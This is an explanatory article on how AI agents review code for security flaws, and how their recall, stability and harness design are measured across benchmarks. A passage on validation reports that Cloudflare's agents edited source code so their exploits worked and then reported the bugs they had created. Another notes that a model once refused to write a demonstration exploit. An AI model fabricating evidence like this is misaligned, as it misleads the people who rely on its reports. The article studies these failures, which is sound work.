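# Can AI code review find every vulnerability, and find the same ones each time, without a precise security specification?

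## What would it mean for a review to be stable and exhaustive?

AI security review uses a large language model to look for security flaws in existing code. The model usually works inside a harness, a program that decides which files the model reads, gives it tools for searching and running code, and checks its answers. The model reads the code, follows up suspicious places, sometimes runs the code to test them, and returns a list of findings, each giving a place in the code and a claimed cause. A run is one complete review of a fixed version of the code with a fixed configuration. Luo, Zafar and colleagues built a reviewing tool at the National University of Singapore. Their paper, *CODE-AUGUR* (2026), describes audits run entirely by AI agents that found critical vulnerabilities in basic, widely used software, many of them hidden for years. The people who maintain such software want to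 know whether anything exploitable is left after a review, and whether a second review of the same code would return the same list.

Take a company website that lets customers download reports. A browser asks for an address such as `/download?name=march.pdf`, and the piece of code that answers requests to that address, the endpoint, looks like this:

```python
@app.get("/download")
def download(name):
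    return open("/srv/reports/" + name).read()
```

The code appends the name to the folder path and opens the resulting file. If a visitor sends `../../etc/passwd` as the name, the two `..` steps lead out of the reports folder to the root of the disk, and the server returns its list of user accounts. This flaw is called path traversal. It is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets an attacker make the program break a security property.

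Someone who says that AI review "works" on code like this may mean that it finds real flaws, finds all of them, finds the same ones each time, or reports no false ones. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another. For instance, a report that a model found an impressive old bug supports only the claim that AI review finds real flaws.

### Ten flaws and two runs

Suppose a program has exactly ten vulnerabilities, numbered 1 to 10, and someone has the full list. On Monday, a run of the review reports vulnerabilities 1 to 6 and two false alarms. On Tuesday, an identical run reports vulnerabilities 4 to 8 and one new false alarm.

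Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities known to be present that a review reports, which was 60% on Monday and 50% on Tuesday. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real vulnerabilities, which was 75% on Monday (6 of 8) and 83% on Tuesday (5 of 6). Stability is the degree to which identical runs report the same findings. Researchers often measure it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of findings that two runs share by the number that at least one of them reported. Both runs reported flaws 4, 5 and 6, and together they reported flaws 1 to 8, so the index for the real flaws is 3/8, or 0.375. Including the false alarms lowers it to 3/11, or about 0.27.

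The union of the two runs contains eleven distinct findings, eight of them real. Compared with either day alone, pooling the runs raises recall to 80% but lowers precision to 73%. Both runs missed flaws 9 and 10, and neither list contains any evidence of them.

A review is exhaustive if it reports every exploitable vulnerability within a stated scope. If every run were exhaustive, all runs would report the same real flaws, since there is only one complete list. But runs can agree without being exhaustive, as two more imaginary reviewers of the same program show.

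| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Recall of each run | Flaws in every run | Recall of the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| Wanderer | 1–4 | 4–7 | 7–10 | 40% | 0 | 100% |

The Repeater is perfectly stable, but it misses the same half of the flaws on every run. Static analysis tools, which search code by fixed rules, are also stable by design. They give the same output for the same code and never find a flaw that no rule covers. The Wanderer finds fewer flaws than the Repeater in any single run but finds all of them in three. Without a list of all the flaws, though, its owner can't tell after the third run whether a fourth would find more.

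Measured reviews fall between these extremes. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran several models, including GPT-5.5, twice each. The Jaccard index of a model's two sets of confirmed security findings ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, and an average run recovered about 68% to 91% of what the model found in the two runs combined. The second range follows from the first, because if two runs have Jaccard index J, the average run contains (1 + J)/2 of their union. (For Monday and Tuesday, this is 69%.) Both ranges compare a model only with its own findings, so they don't measure recall, and the Repeater would score 100%.

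A review can return a similar number of findings each time and still be unstable, because the findings themselves can differ. *The History Is the Detector*, a study from September 2026, made ten identical runs of an AI-based scanner on one snapshot of Pillow, a Python image-processing library. Each run returned between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 distinct findings appeared in all ten runs.

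Measuring stability even requires deciding what counts as the same finding. In a benchmark published in June 2026, the security company Snyk treats two findings as the same when the vulnerability type, file and line all match. On the download endpoint, one run might flag the line that accepts the name and another the line that opens the file. Anyone fixing the code would see one vulnerability, but a strict line-by-line comparison would count two findings and record a disagreement.

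### Scoring without the full list

Real programs do not come with a list of their flaws, so researchers score a review against a ground truth, a list of vulnerabilities compiled by other means that is nearly always incomplete. Some researchers plant flaws in existing software, while others collect flaws that have already been disclosed, many of which have a public identifier called a CVE. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) uses the output of Snyk Code, a scanner that Snyk sells, as its reference. It labels a model's finding outside that reference "unmatched", which is sensible because the finding could be a false alarm or a real flaw that the scanner missed.

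The difference affects the scores. Suppose one of Monday's two false alarms was actually an eleventh vulnerability. Monday's true precision was then 7 of 8 and its true recall 7 of 11, but the scoresheet still shows 6 of 8 and 6 of 10. Flaws missing from both the ground truth and the review are a worse problem for measuring exhaustiveness, because they don't affect any score. If the program had ten more flaws that nobody had noticed, Monday's true recall would be 30%, but the scoresheet would still show 60%.

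### Which executions count as bugs

The toy program also hid a harder problem, by assuming that somebody could say what a flaw is. Luo and colleagues put the matter in a compact notation. Let P be the program and I the set of inputs that an attacker within scope can supply. Write Π_P(I) for the executions that P goes through on those inputs, and ERR for the set of error states. The bugs are then

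Π_P(I) ∩ ERR

which one can read as the executions that the attacker can cause and that reach an error state.

For the download endpoint, the set I could be every string an anonymous visitor can send as a name, and ERR could be the states in which the server has opened a file outside `/srv/reports`. Both `../../etc/passwd` and `../../etc/hosts` lead to executions in the intersection, as do countless other strings, so a count like "ten flaws" already groups executions by their cause.

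Changing the sets can remove or add a vulnerability without any change to the code. If the endpoint is behind a login for administrators, who may read every file on the server anyway, then no attacker's input reaches those lines and the vulnerability is gone. If anonymous visitors can still reach the endpoint, but ERR also contains the states in which one customer has received another customer's report, then the input `bob-march.pdf`, an ordinary file name, becomes an attack. A repair that blocks `..` would not stop it. Which of these situations the company is in can't be determined from the three lines of code.

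So "exhaustive" has no meaning until someone has fixed both sets. A review that caught every escape from the reports folder would be complete under the narrower ERR but would miss the most damaging flaw under the wider one. Security engineers fix I with a threat model, which describes what needs protection, who may attack it and which inputs the attacker controls. Luo and colleagues give an example for the colour-management library Little CMS. Their threat model lists the bytes of the colour profile as attacker-controlled, puts two processing stages in scope, and has a field for what is out of scope.

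Existing tools can supply part of ERR. In languages such as C, a memory-error detector stops the program when it reads past the end of a buffer, so it serves as an oracle, an automatic check that an execution went wrong. No general-purpose detector exists for "Alice received Bob's report", because finding a file and sending it is normal behaviour for a server. That part of ERR requires a security specification, a statement of what the program must never allow that is precise enough to judge a given behaviour.

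Some flaws are hard to express in the notation. If a login page responds slightly more slowly for user names that exist, an attacker can learn who has an account. This flaw shows up only when comparing two executions, neither of which is an error state by itself.

Luo and colleagues use a hat to mark the reviewer's picture of the program, so Π̂_P(I) stands for the executions as the reviewer reconstructs them from reading the code. A reviewer whose picture is wrong can miss a bug even when everyone agrees on ERR. Without a written specification, ERR arguably needs a hat too, since the reviewer has to guess it. Two runs may guess differently and disagree even if neither misread the code. Guessing also makes an empty list of findings hard to interpret because, as Luo and colleagues point out, one cannot tell whether the code withstood scrutiny or the assumptions behind the verdict were wrong.

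### Incorrect, or only surprising

According to an old saying among programmers, usually credited to the security researchers Young, Boebert and Kain in the 1980s, a program without a specification cannot be incorrect, only surprising. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller similarly wrote in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", and the programmer has to decide whether the surprise is desired.

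Zeller's later *When Abstraction Fails* (2005) describes a small program that sorts numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it prints 7, 8, 9. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0, 11. The program doesn't crash and its output is in order, so the result is wrong only if the output is supposed to contain the same numbers as the input. The error occurs because the count that the main program passes differs by one from the count that the sorting function uses. A programmer can fix either side, depending on what the count is supposed to mean. Even the location of the flaw, which every finding has to state, therefore depends on an unwritten convention.

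Taken literally, the saying goes too far. A website owner doesn't need a written specification to object when strangers read the server's account list. Zeller acknowledges that in practice the programmer decides what is right and repairs the program according to an implied specification. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) similarly defines a security specification as the expectations that developers and security teams hold about how code must behave to remain safe, and a vulnerability as a departure from those expectations that creates a risk. Its example is a program that opens an encrypted connection and receives the server's certificate but never checks that the certificate belongs to the intended server. The code looks correct to a reader who does not know that the check is required. An internet standard has required it since 1999, but individual projects seldom repeat the rule in their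 own documentation.

The saying therefore matters most in the less obvious cases, where reasonable owners could want different things, as with Bob's report. Writing everything down wouldn't solve this either. Zeller observes that a specification covering every aspect of a program's state would be as complex and error-prone as the program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even if the company settles I and ERR, watching the program run cannot show that no attack exists. Herley explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that an arbitrary system is secure. For example, testing a thousand harmless file names does not show that the next one is harmless. Ruling out every attack requires an argument that covers all of I at once, and there is a classical limit on machines that produce such arguments.

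In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. Behaviour is what a program does when it runs. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a program's text contains the word `open`, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever open a forbidden file.

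The endpoint example can be used to show why. Any program Q can be wrapped in another program that simulates Q step by step without letting it touch a file, then opens `/etc/passwd` if Q finishes. The wrapper breaks the rule about files if and only if Q finishes. A reviewer that judged every program correctly could therefore tell whether any given Q finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do. A language model in a harness is also an algorithm, so making it more capable will not remove this limit.

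The theorem rules out only a single procedure that, for every program, always finishes, never misses a violation and never raises a false alarm. Dropping one of these requirements makes a good deal possible. A tool can flag every file operation that might receive text from a user, and so miss no path traversal of that form, but it will also flag plenty of safe code. Even flagging every line of a program achieves perfect recall. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs, has the opposite limitation, since it reports only the violations it triggers and misses the rest. For systems with a finite number of states, model checking can in principle determine exactly whether a violation exists.

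The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. If the endpoint accepted only the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and looked each up in a fixed table of three reports, a reader could see that no input opens any other file. Most programs are far closer to that than to the wrapped Q, because people wrote them to be understood. Undecidability is therefore a poor explanation for the flaws that AI reviewers miss. In the Little CMS bug that Luo and colleagues use as their example, one wildcard value gets past a check. The bug is hard to notice because the cause and the damage are in different source files, but a reader who examines the relevant code together can confirm it.

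Even the simplest proof doesn't settle what the company meant. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues that a proof can only show that a program conforms to a specification, not that it is correct as such. The three-report endpoint provably opens no file outside its table, but if one of the three reports is Bob's, the endpoint will still give it to Alice.

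## How does an AI reviewer search a codebase, and where can it lose a bug?

The download endpoint is short enough to read whole, but real programs often run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads) holds about 3.5 megabytes of raw code, according to *The Augmented Auditor*, a talk from the security company Synacktiv (Tellier and Vincent, 2026). An AI reviewer therefore has to choose what to read, and it can't report a bug in code it never opened.

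In the simplest setup, the AI agent decides which files to open and what to try. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving one agent a container, an isolated environment with the program inside, and in effect asking it to find a vulnerability. They work at Anthropic, which built the model. Since nobody has told the agent which types of flaw to look for, it can find one that no rule anticipates.

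An AI reviewer's weak point is how little of a codebase it can cover in one session. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of the same model's work on more than fifty of the company's own repositories, estimates that a single session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line codebase. After that, the context window fills up and the agent has to compress its notes, which can discard findings it has already made. Cloudflare's engineers also saw the model drift towards types of attack that had already worked for it. The 0.1% figure was not measured, and newer models may do better.

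Even so, simply asking a model to look for bugs can turn up more of them than more systematic methods do. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) compared this approach with symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values and solves for inputs that cause a failure. On eleven web applications, symbolic execution found 221 reproducible bugs of all kinds, and the same model found 1,824 when asked directly. But the model missed a third of the 221, mostly bugs that only an unusual input value triggers.

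Many harness builders have responded by splitting the review into stages. The harness first sets a threat model and lists the places worth checking. Agents then collect the relevant code around each place, propose an attack, look for reasons it would fail, and try it on a running program. People review what remains. Each stage works only from what the previous stage passed on, so a bug missed early is rarely found later.

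### Settling the scope

Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes a staged harness called AVDH, which consultants at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, had used for ten months by August 2026. Its agents first work out what kind of software they are reviewing, mark folders to skip, such as unit tests, and map how the program handles logins, permissions and requests. One agent turns this into a threat model, which a consultant checks before the review continues.

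The check is worth a person's time because mistakes in the threat model affect every later stage. If the draft wrongly places the download endpoint behind an administrator login, the harness will discard a correct path traversal report as irrelevant. Skipping folders can also lose bugs, since a "test" folder sometimes contains code that the released program uses.

### Listing the places to check

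AVDH next lists entry points, where outside input comes in, such as the web addresses a program answers. A small, fast model reads every file in scope to find them, and the review works forward from there. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes an open-source tool that also keeps only code reachable from outside, which cuts the code to analyse by up to 97%. This filtering depends on an accurate map of which functions call which. Many programs choose the function to call while they are running, for instance from a configuration file. If the map lacks that link, the review skips the code behind it.

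A reviewer can also work backward from the sinks, the operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input, but it then needs to know every sink. Tellier and Vincent asked their audience to name every Java call that rebuilds objects from stored data, a step that can let an attacker run code. The list of sinks grows with every library, data format and language.

BUGSTONE-E2E, the IBM Research scanner behind the ten Pillow runs, searches for mistakes that developers have already fixed elsewhere. *The History Is the Detector* describes how IBM's researchers built its list of rules. They started with 19,325 high-severity CVEs from 2022 to 2026 and traced 5,902 to public source code. They could verify the fixing commit, the change that removed the flaw, for 2,710 of these. For 766 of the 2,710, the public record had no usable link to the commit, so an agent searched the project's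 history for it. The researchers then had models compare the code before and after each fix and write a reusable rule. Merging overlapping rules left 1,033.

One rule covers command injection in Python and is based on thirteen CVEs from different projects. Its anchor is a call that runs a shell command, such as `os.system`, and its condition is that outside data reaches the call without adequate quoting. The anchor must be an operation that was there before the fix, because a rule anchored on the safety check that a developer added would find repaired code instead of vulnerable code.

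BUGSTONE-E2E starts applying the rules without a model. A parser lists every call in the source files that matches an anchor. It produces the same list each time, but a flaw without a matching rule never gets onto it. IBM's researchers rolled Pillow back to an old version that still had 21 vulnerabilities disclosed later. The parser never listed 14 of them, and for eight of those the scanner had no rule for that type of weakness.

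More rules would help with only some of these. The researchers exclude one-off design flaws, configuration errors and conditions that span many operations. An example from their separate test on the encryption library wolfSSL is a flaw that reuses a value meant for a single encryption. Each call looks fine alone, and no reviewer in the test reported the flaw.

### Cutting the list down

A list of every dangerous call is far too long for a model to examine at reasonable cost. Across 15 projects, BUGSTONE-E2E's parser produced about 745,000 candidates, and a cheap filter reduced them to 293,000.

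To build the filter, the reviewing model first judges a sample of candidates. An agent then looks for harmless patterns that recur among them and turns those patterns into simple syntax checks. If a check is inconclusive, the candidate stays. On 979 sampled candidates, the new filters removed 261 of the 814 that the model had called false alarms and none of the 165 that it had called bugs or left undecided. This is limited evidence that the filters keep real bugs, because the researchers built them to pass this test and the labels came from a model that can be wrong. On Pillow, the filter removed two of the seven real vulnerabilities that the parser had listed.

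A model can also do the filtering, and the results have been better where this has been tested. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) tested seven models on 961 sinks, 52 of them exploitable. Each model kept at least 50 of the 52 exploitable sinks while removing 23% to 66% of all sinks.

### Judging one candidate

The remaining candidates go to a model, and harnesses differ in how much they give it to judge at once. BUGSTONE-E2E has the model judge, for each candidate, whether a specific call site breaks a specific rule. It groups a few candidates only if they share a rule and a file. The agent can look at callers, guards and data flow, and it has to support its verdict with evidence from the code. Because the task is so small, IBM could use a cheap model, gpt-5-mini.

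In AVDH, the model gets a wider question about each entry point. One agent first gathers the relevant code, such as permission checks several files away. Another then looks for missing or wrong access checks, and another traces the user's input to see whether it reaches a sink.

The difference would matter for the download endpoint. Once a developer has blocked `..` in file names, a rule about path traversal correctly marks the endpoint safe from that attack, but Alice can still download Bob's report. An agent that checks who may fetch which file might notice this.

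Agents judge other real bugs safe because they lack information. In the Java test, five models dismissed the same exploitable sink after collecting too little of the data's path. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also dismissed a second sink because it misjudged which variables an attacker could control. Some harnesses record a clean result when no review took place. Cloudflare warns in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) that a model provider's error message can arrive as ordinary response text, making a failed task look like a finished one with no findings. Its harness now repeats any search that returns nothing.

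The Pillow figures make it possible to follow real bugs through these stages. Seven of the 21 vulnerabilities made the list, five of those seven survived the filter, and a typical run reported one of the five:

7/21 × 5/7 × 1/5 = 1/21

Even if the model judged every candidate correctly, the scanner would find only 5 of the 21 flaws, because 16 of its 20 misses happened before the model looked at anything. These numbers are small, come from one library, and count only flaws that somebody later disclosed.

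### Trying to refute the hypothesis

Google Cloud reported in June 2026 that fewer than 7% of the flaws reported by naive AI scanning were real. To filter out such false positives, most staged harnesses use further agents to try to disprove each suspected flaw, but these agents can wrongly reject a real bug.

AVDH deliberately generates too many hypotheses and lets the consultant set a confidence threshold for passing them on. Several agents then judge each one that passes at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, and another agent weighs their verdicts. Each hypothesis is marked confirmed, disproven or rejected. "Rejected" means that it falls outside the threat model or doesn't count as a vulnerability. The post doesn't report how many real flaws this process discards.

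Several judges help only if they don't all make the same mistake. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) ran a process of this kind on seven targets for 31 days, and the agents rejected about 135 of 171 candidates. One rejected candidate was an integer overflow in Little CMS. The agents voted unanimously against it because the smallest input they knew would trigger it was 174 megabytes, too large for an attacker to deliver. They had ruled out only one attack, but they rejected the bug itself. Another agent, assigned to look for other ways to trigger the overflow, found a 4.8-kilobyte input, and Agarwal overrode the vote. The flaw is now CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal did not measure recall, so the other rejections may include more cases like this.

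Agreement also misled the agents into accepting a flaw that did not exist. More than 80 of them endorsed the claim that an attacker could decrypt messages by watching how the encryption library OpenSSL reacted to malformed ones. A fresh agent compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases and saw that the reactions did not differ.

Some evidence suggests that a careful filter can avoid losing real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested this with EVIDENT, a tool that wraps suspicious code in a small driver program so that a conventional analyser can check it. Of 200 warnings, 40 were confirmed bugs, and EVIDENT kept all 40 with each of four models. With GPT-5.5, it also removed 102 of the 160 false alarms. However, the sample is small, and losing none of 40 bugs is statistically compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

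### Running the code

A working proof of concept settles many of these arguments, and BUGSTONE-E2E tries to produce one for each finding. One agent builds the project in an isolated machine, often with a memory-error detector switched on. Another agent tries to trigger the findings one at a time, and the harness restores the machine between attempts. IBM's researchers report results for 14 projects.

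| Evidence for the finding | Findings |
|---|---|
| Matched a rule and passed the cheap filter | 173,724 |
| Model judged it a bug after reading the code | 2,933 |
| Went on to the validation stage | 2,125 |
| Produced a crash, memory error or other signal when run | 644 |
| Had a live proof of concept | 224 |
| Met the strictest standard, "confirmed exploitable" | 62 |

The table has 62 real bugs, but the other 2,871 findings are not necessarily all mistakes. At the validation stage, IBM's agents rejected 1,099 findings as not a bug or not exploitable. Another 382 had a plausible argument from the code but gave no signal when run. The remaining 808 never went through validation because the researchers had not spent the computing time on them, and 704 of those are in the operating system FreeBSD.

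In FreeBSD, 459 of the 1,485 examined findings (31%) produced a signal. Counting the untested findings as failures would distort the result by lowering that figure to 21%. If the untested findings are as good as the tested ones, roughly 220 more would produce a signal in FreeBSD alone.

A failed test needs the same care, because the test environment may be at fault. Suppose an agent copies the download endpoint into a fresh container and sends `../../etc/passwd`. On Linux the attack fails if the container has no folder `/srv/reports`, because the system can't step up from a folder that doesn't exist. On the company's real server the folder exists and the attack works. If the agent reports "not exploitable", it hides a real vulnerability. If it reports "could not be tested", someone can see that the container needs fixing. Missing dependencies and special hardware requirements cause the same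 problem on a larger scale. If a harness doesn't separate the two verdicts, software that is hard to build will look safer than it is.

Harness builders differ in how they handle this. IBM records the two outcomes separately. Cloudflare's engineers treat a finding without a working proof of concept as fake, but their harness also has a "needs repro" category and a wishlist where agents can ask for what they lack. By June 2026, agents had written to the wishlist 25,472 times across 128 repositories, in one case to ask for a FreeBSD machine. Once a person supplies the missing item, the harness repeats the task. Mandiant's consultants discard findings that fail an attempted reproduction, and Google's post mentions no separate category for findings they could not run.

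A proof of concept can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the program. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview once confirmed several serious memory bugs and then refused to write a demonstration exploit. The counts can depend on how findings are recorded. IBM's table shows no finding with runtime evidence in OpenAI's Python library, yet the same paper describes testing patches for eleven findings in that library, all with reproducible proofs of concept.

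Running an exploit can also produce false proof of a bug. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. The harness now runs every proof of concept against the unmodified code.

Running code at the validation stage cannot make up for bugs missing from the list of suspicions, because that stage only tests the suspicions it receives, one by one. An agent that suspects path traversal sends `../../etc/passwd`. It has no reason to log in as Alice and request Bob's report, and no detector would flag the result if it did. Validation removes false findings and can confirm a real bug that a mistaken argument would have dismissed, but it does not help with the 14 Pillow flaws that never made the list. Agents that run code during the search are a partial exception. Cloudflare's agents compile and attack small pieces of a program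 while they search, and they can start a new search when something unexpected turns up.

### What people do with the findings

A person still has to decide which findings to fix. By June 2026, Cloudflare's harness had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 passed validation. The company merged these with findings from another harness and removed duplicates and low-risk or misfiled reports, which left its engineers with 7,245 to deal with.

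A real bug can be lost after an AI reviewer reports it if nobody has time to check it. Agarwal reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. People may also dismiss a finding as minor when it is one part of a serious attack. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a staged workflow at the security company Quarkslab that found flaws in the remote-desktop software FreeRDP, which an attacker could chain together to run code on another machine. Quarkslab made chaining a separate step after triage, with a researcher checking the findings and guiding the work.

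## How many of the vulnerabilities present does AI review find?

The best-known results of 2026 are counts of bugs found. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of them were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla bases a high rating on symptoms such as memory errors and doesn't usually build an exploit to check, so not all of the 180 can be exploited in practice. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

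Anthropic also scans open-source software with its own models and reports the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That percentage doesn't necessarily apply to the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. The confirmed findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Some totals fell in the November update, mostly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

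Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran the largest campaign. Zou (2026), in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, reports that Unit 42's NOVA system found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, all confirmed by the system's own validation. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 named no affected project and published no CVE, so outsiders can't check the number.

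NOVA's total also depends heavily on what it scanned. It reported 7,973 findings in 82 of the projects, mostly large applications and system software, or about 97 each. The other 3,833 were Go and JavaScript packages, which averaged 1.6 findings each. A campaign that scanned more large applications would report a higher count without being better at finding bugs.

None of these counts comes with an estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities, so they don't show what share was found. The 271 security bugs Mythos Preview found in Firefox would be 90% of the total if there were 300 before the scan, and 9% if there were 3,000. Mozilla doesn't claim to have found everything, and it mostly scanned selected files and functions.

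The Firefox work also shows that an earlier count of bugs gave little indication of how many were left. Anthropic reports in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) that the 271 bugs are more than ten times what Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the older model found at most 27. Some of Mozilla's published examples are 15 and 20 years old. If nearly all of the 271 were already in the code during the earlier review, that review found at most 27 of a combined 298, or about 9%. Mozilla also improved its harness between the two reviews, so the increase isn't due to the model alone.

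Comparing what several models find in the same code gives a minimum for the number of vulnerabilities present. Unit 42 did this with 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the least productive found 93 that no other model found. The projects therefore contained at least 235 + 93 = 328, so the most productive model found at most 72% of the total. Its true share could be far lower, because the 328 excludes any that every model missed.

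### Rolling wolfSSL back

Researchers can get a better count of the vulnerabilities present by reviewing an old version of a program, as IBM researchers did with Pillow. *The History Is the Detector* did the same with wolfSSL. It rolled the code back to version 5.8.4, collected the 68 CVEs named in the release notes of the next three versions, and traced 64 of them to specific places in the old code.

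They then ran five configurations on it, each with default settings. A finding counted as a hit if it named the same file and function as one of the later fixes.

| System | Model | Found, of 64 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUGSTONE-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 | 52% |
| BUGSTONE-E2E, both configurations pooled | gpt-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5 | 35 | 55% |
| OpenAI's Codex security harness | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 34% |
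| Anthropic's open-source harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 23% |
| Visa's Vulnerability Agentic Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5% |
| All five configurations pooled | | 43 | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.8 found 15 flaws in one harness and 3 in the other, so a recall figure describes a model and harness together. The highest score came from the cheapest of the three OpenAI and Anthropic models, which worked through IBM's list of suspicious places. That system also reported the most findings. BUGSTONE-E2E's two configurations reported 103 and 70, the Codex harness reported 52, and the other two reported at most 26 each.

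Of the 64 flaws, 21 were not found by any system. Four of these are in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the harnesses could parse. The other 17 are in code that the reviewers could, in principle, have read.

One of the 21 is the flaw mentioned earlier, in which wolfSSL reuses a nonce, a value meant for a single encryption. In the encryption mode concerned, GCM, the software derives a stream of bits K from the key and the nonce, and combines it with the message M by the exclusive-or operation, giving the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K. If two messages share a nonce, they share K, and an eavesdropper can cancel it:

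C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

The eavesdropper now knows how the two messages differ, and anyone who can guess one of them can read the other. Reuse can also let an attacker forge messages.

BUGSTONE-E2E missed the flaw because it has no rule for a condition that spans several encryptions. The other three harnesses don't use IBM's rules, so this doesn't explain why they missed it. AI review can find the flaw, since Anthropic's dashboard lists it, as CVE-2026-5446, among the bugs that Claude found.

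The paper states three caveats. The list of 64 contains only flaws that the vendor disclosed by 24 June 2026, so it omits flaws fixed silently or later. Matching by function is coarse, so a reviewer that reports a different bug in the right function still gets credit. The test covers only one program, wolfSSL, chosen because a list of its flaws was available, so the ranking may not hold for others.

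IBM's researchers also built the system that ranked first, and they don't list this among their caveats. Some of their choices helped competing systems. They had originally scored against nine flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, on which the Anthropic and Visa harnesses both scored zero. Switching to the longer list raised those scores to 15 and 3. Their automatic matching also credited a competing system in two cases where a person had not. But BUGSTONE-E2E's rules come from CVEs published between 2022 and 2026, a period that includes the wolfSSL disclosures. Unless IBM held those CVEs out, a rule learned from one of the 64 flaws could have helped the system find that same flaw.

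The same scanner with the same model had a recall of about 5% on Pillow in a typical run, against 52% on wolfSSL. A company could therefore learn little from either number about the scanner's recall on its own code.

### Nine flaws in one file

Recall can also depend on how many vulnerabilities a file contains. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues tested this in *MultiVulnBench* with 20,000 files in Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, each containing 0, 1, 3, 5 or 9 vulnerabilities. They asked five models to find the vulnerabilities and measured ExactFile, the share of files in which a model correctly identified every one.

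Mistral-3.2-24B, a fairly small open model from 2025, got 95.8% of JavaScript files exactly right when each had one flaw, and 5.2% when each had nine. With nine flaws per file, all five models fell below 10% in every language.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. If the model found each flaw independently with the same 95.8% chance, it would find all nine in 0.958⁹, or about 68%, of the files. The gap between 68% and 5.2% shows that the model also became worse at finding each flaw. Gupta and colleagues report that precision stayed near 1 while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to 0.577. With precision at 1, recall R satisfies

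0.577 = 2R / (1 + R)

so R is about 41%, or between three and four of the nine flaws. The models reported few false alarms and simply left most of the flaws out.

This result is severe, but it comes from a weak form of review. The prompts were zero-shot (plain requests with no worked examples), whereas a modern harness would make many separate requests about the same file. BUGSTONE-E2E has its model judge a few candidates at a time, partly to avoid this kind of overload. The experiment still shows why a benchmark with one flaw per file can make a reviewer look nearly exhaustive. Even a reviewer that finds each flaw 93% of the time, independently, would find all the flaws in a nine-flaw file only about half the time.

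### Known flaws in whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It was first released in January and later revised with newer models. The researchers assembled 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C and C++ projects and 155 in Java projects. They tested five specialised AI detectors, four conventional static analysis tools and two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) on them.

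The general agents did best by a wide margin. The table totals their results and those of CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool.

| Vulnerabilities | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (110) | 66 (60%) | 65 (59%) | 15 (14%) |
| Java (155) | 99 (64%) | 127 (82%) | 22 (14%) |
| All (265) | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) | 37 (14%) |
| Path traversal only (49) | 37 (76%) | 44 (90%) | 16 (33%) |
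| Use of freed memory only (25) | 10 (40%) | 9 (36%) | 0 |

These figures are higher than the wolfSSL ones, but the task was easier. The prompts named the type of weakness to look for, whereas an ordinary review has to consider every type. The flaws also came from benchmarks published before August 2025, when both models' training data ends, so that data may include information about some of them.

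The harness mattered here too. RepoAudit, a specialised detector that follows a fixed sequence of prompts, found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. When Li and colleagues replaced the specialised detectors' original, older models with GPT-5.4, recall barely changed.

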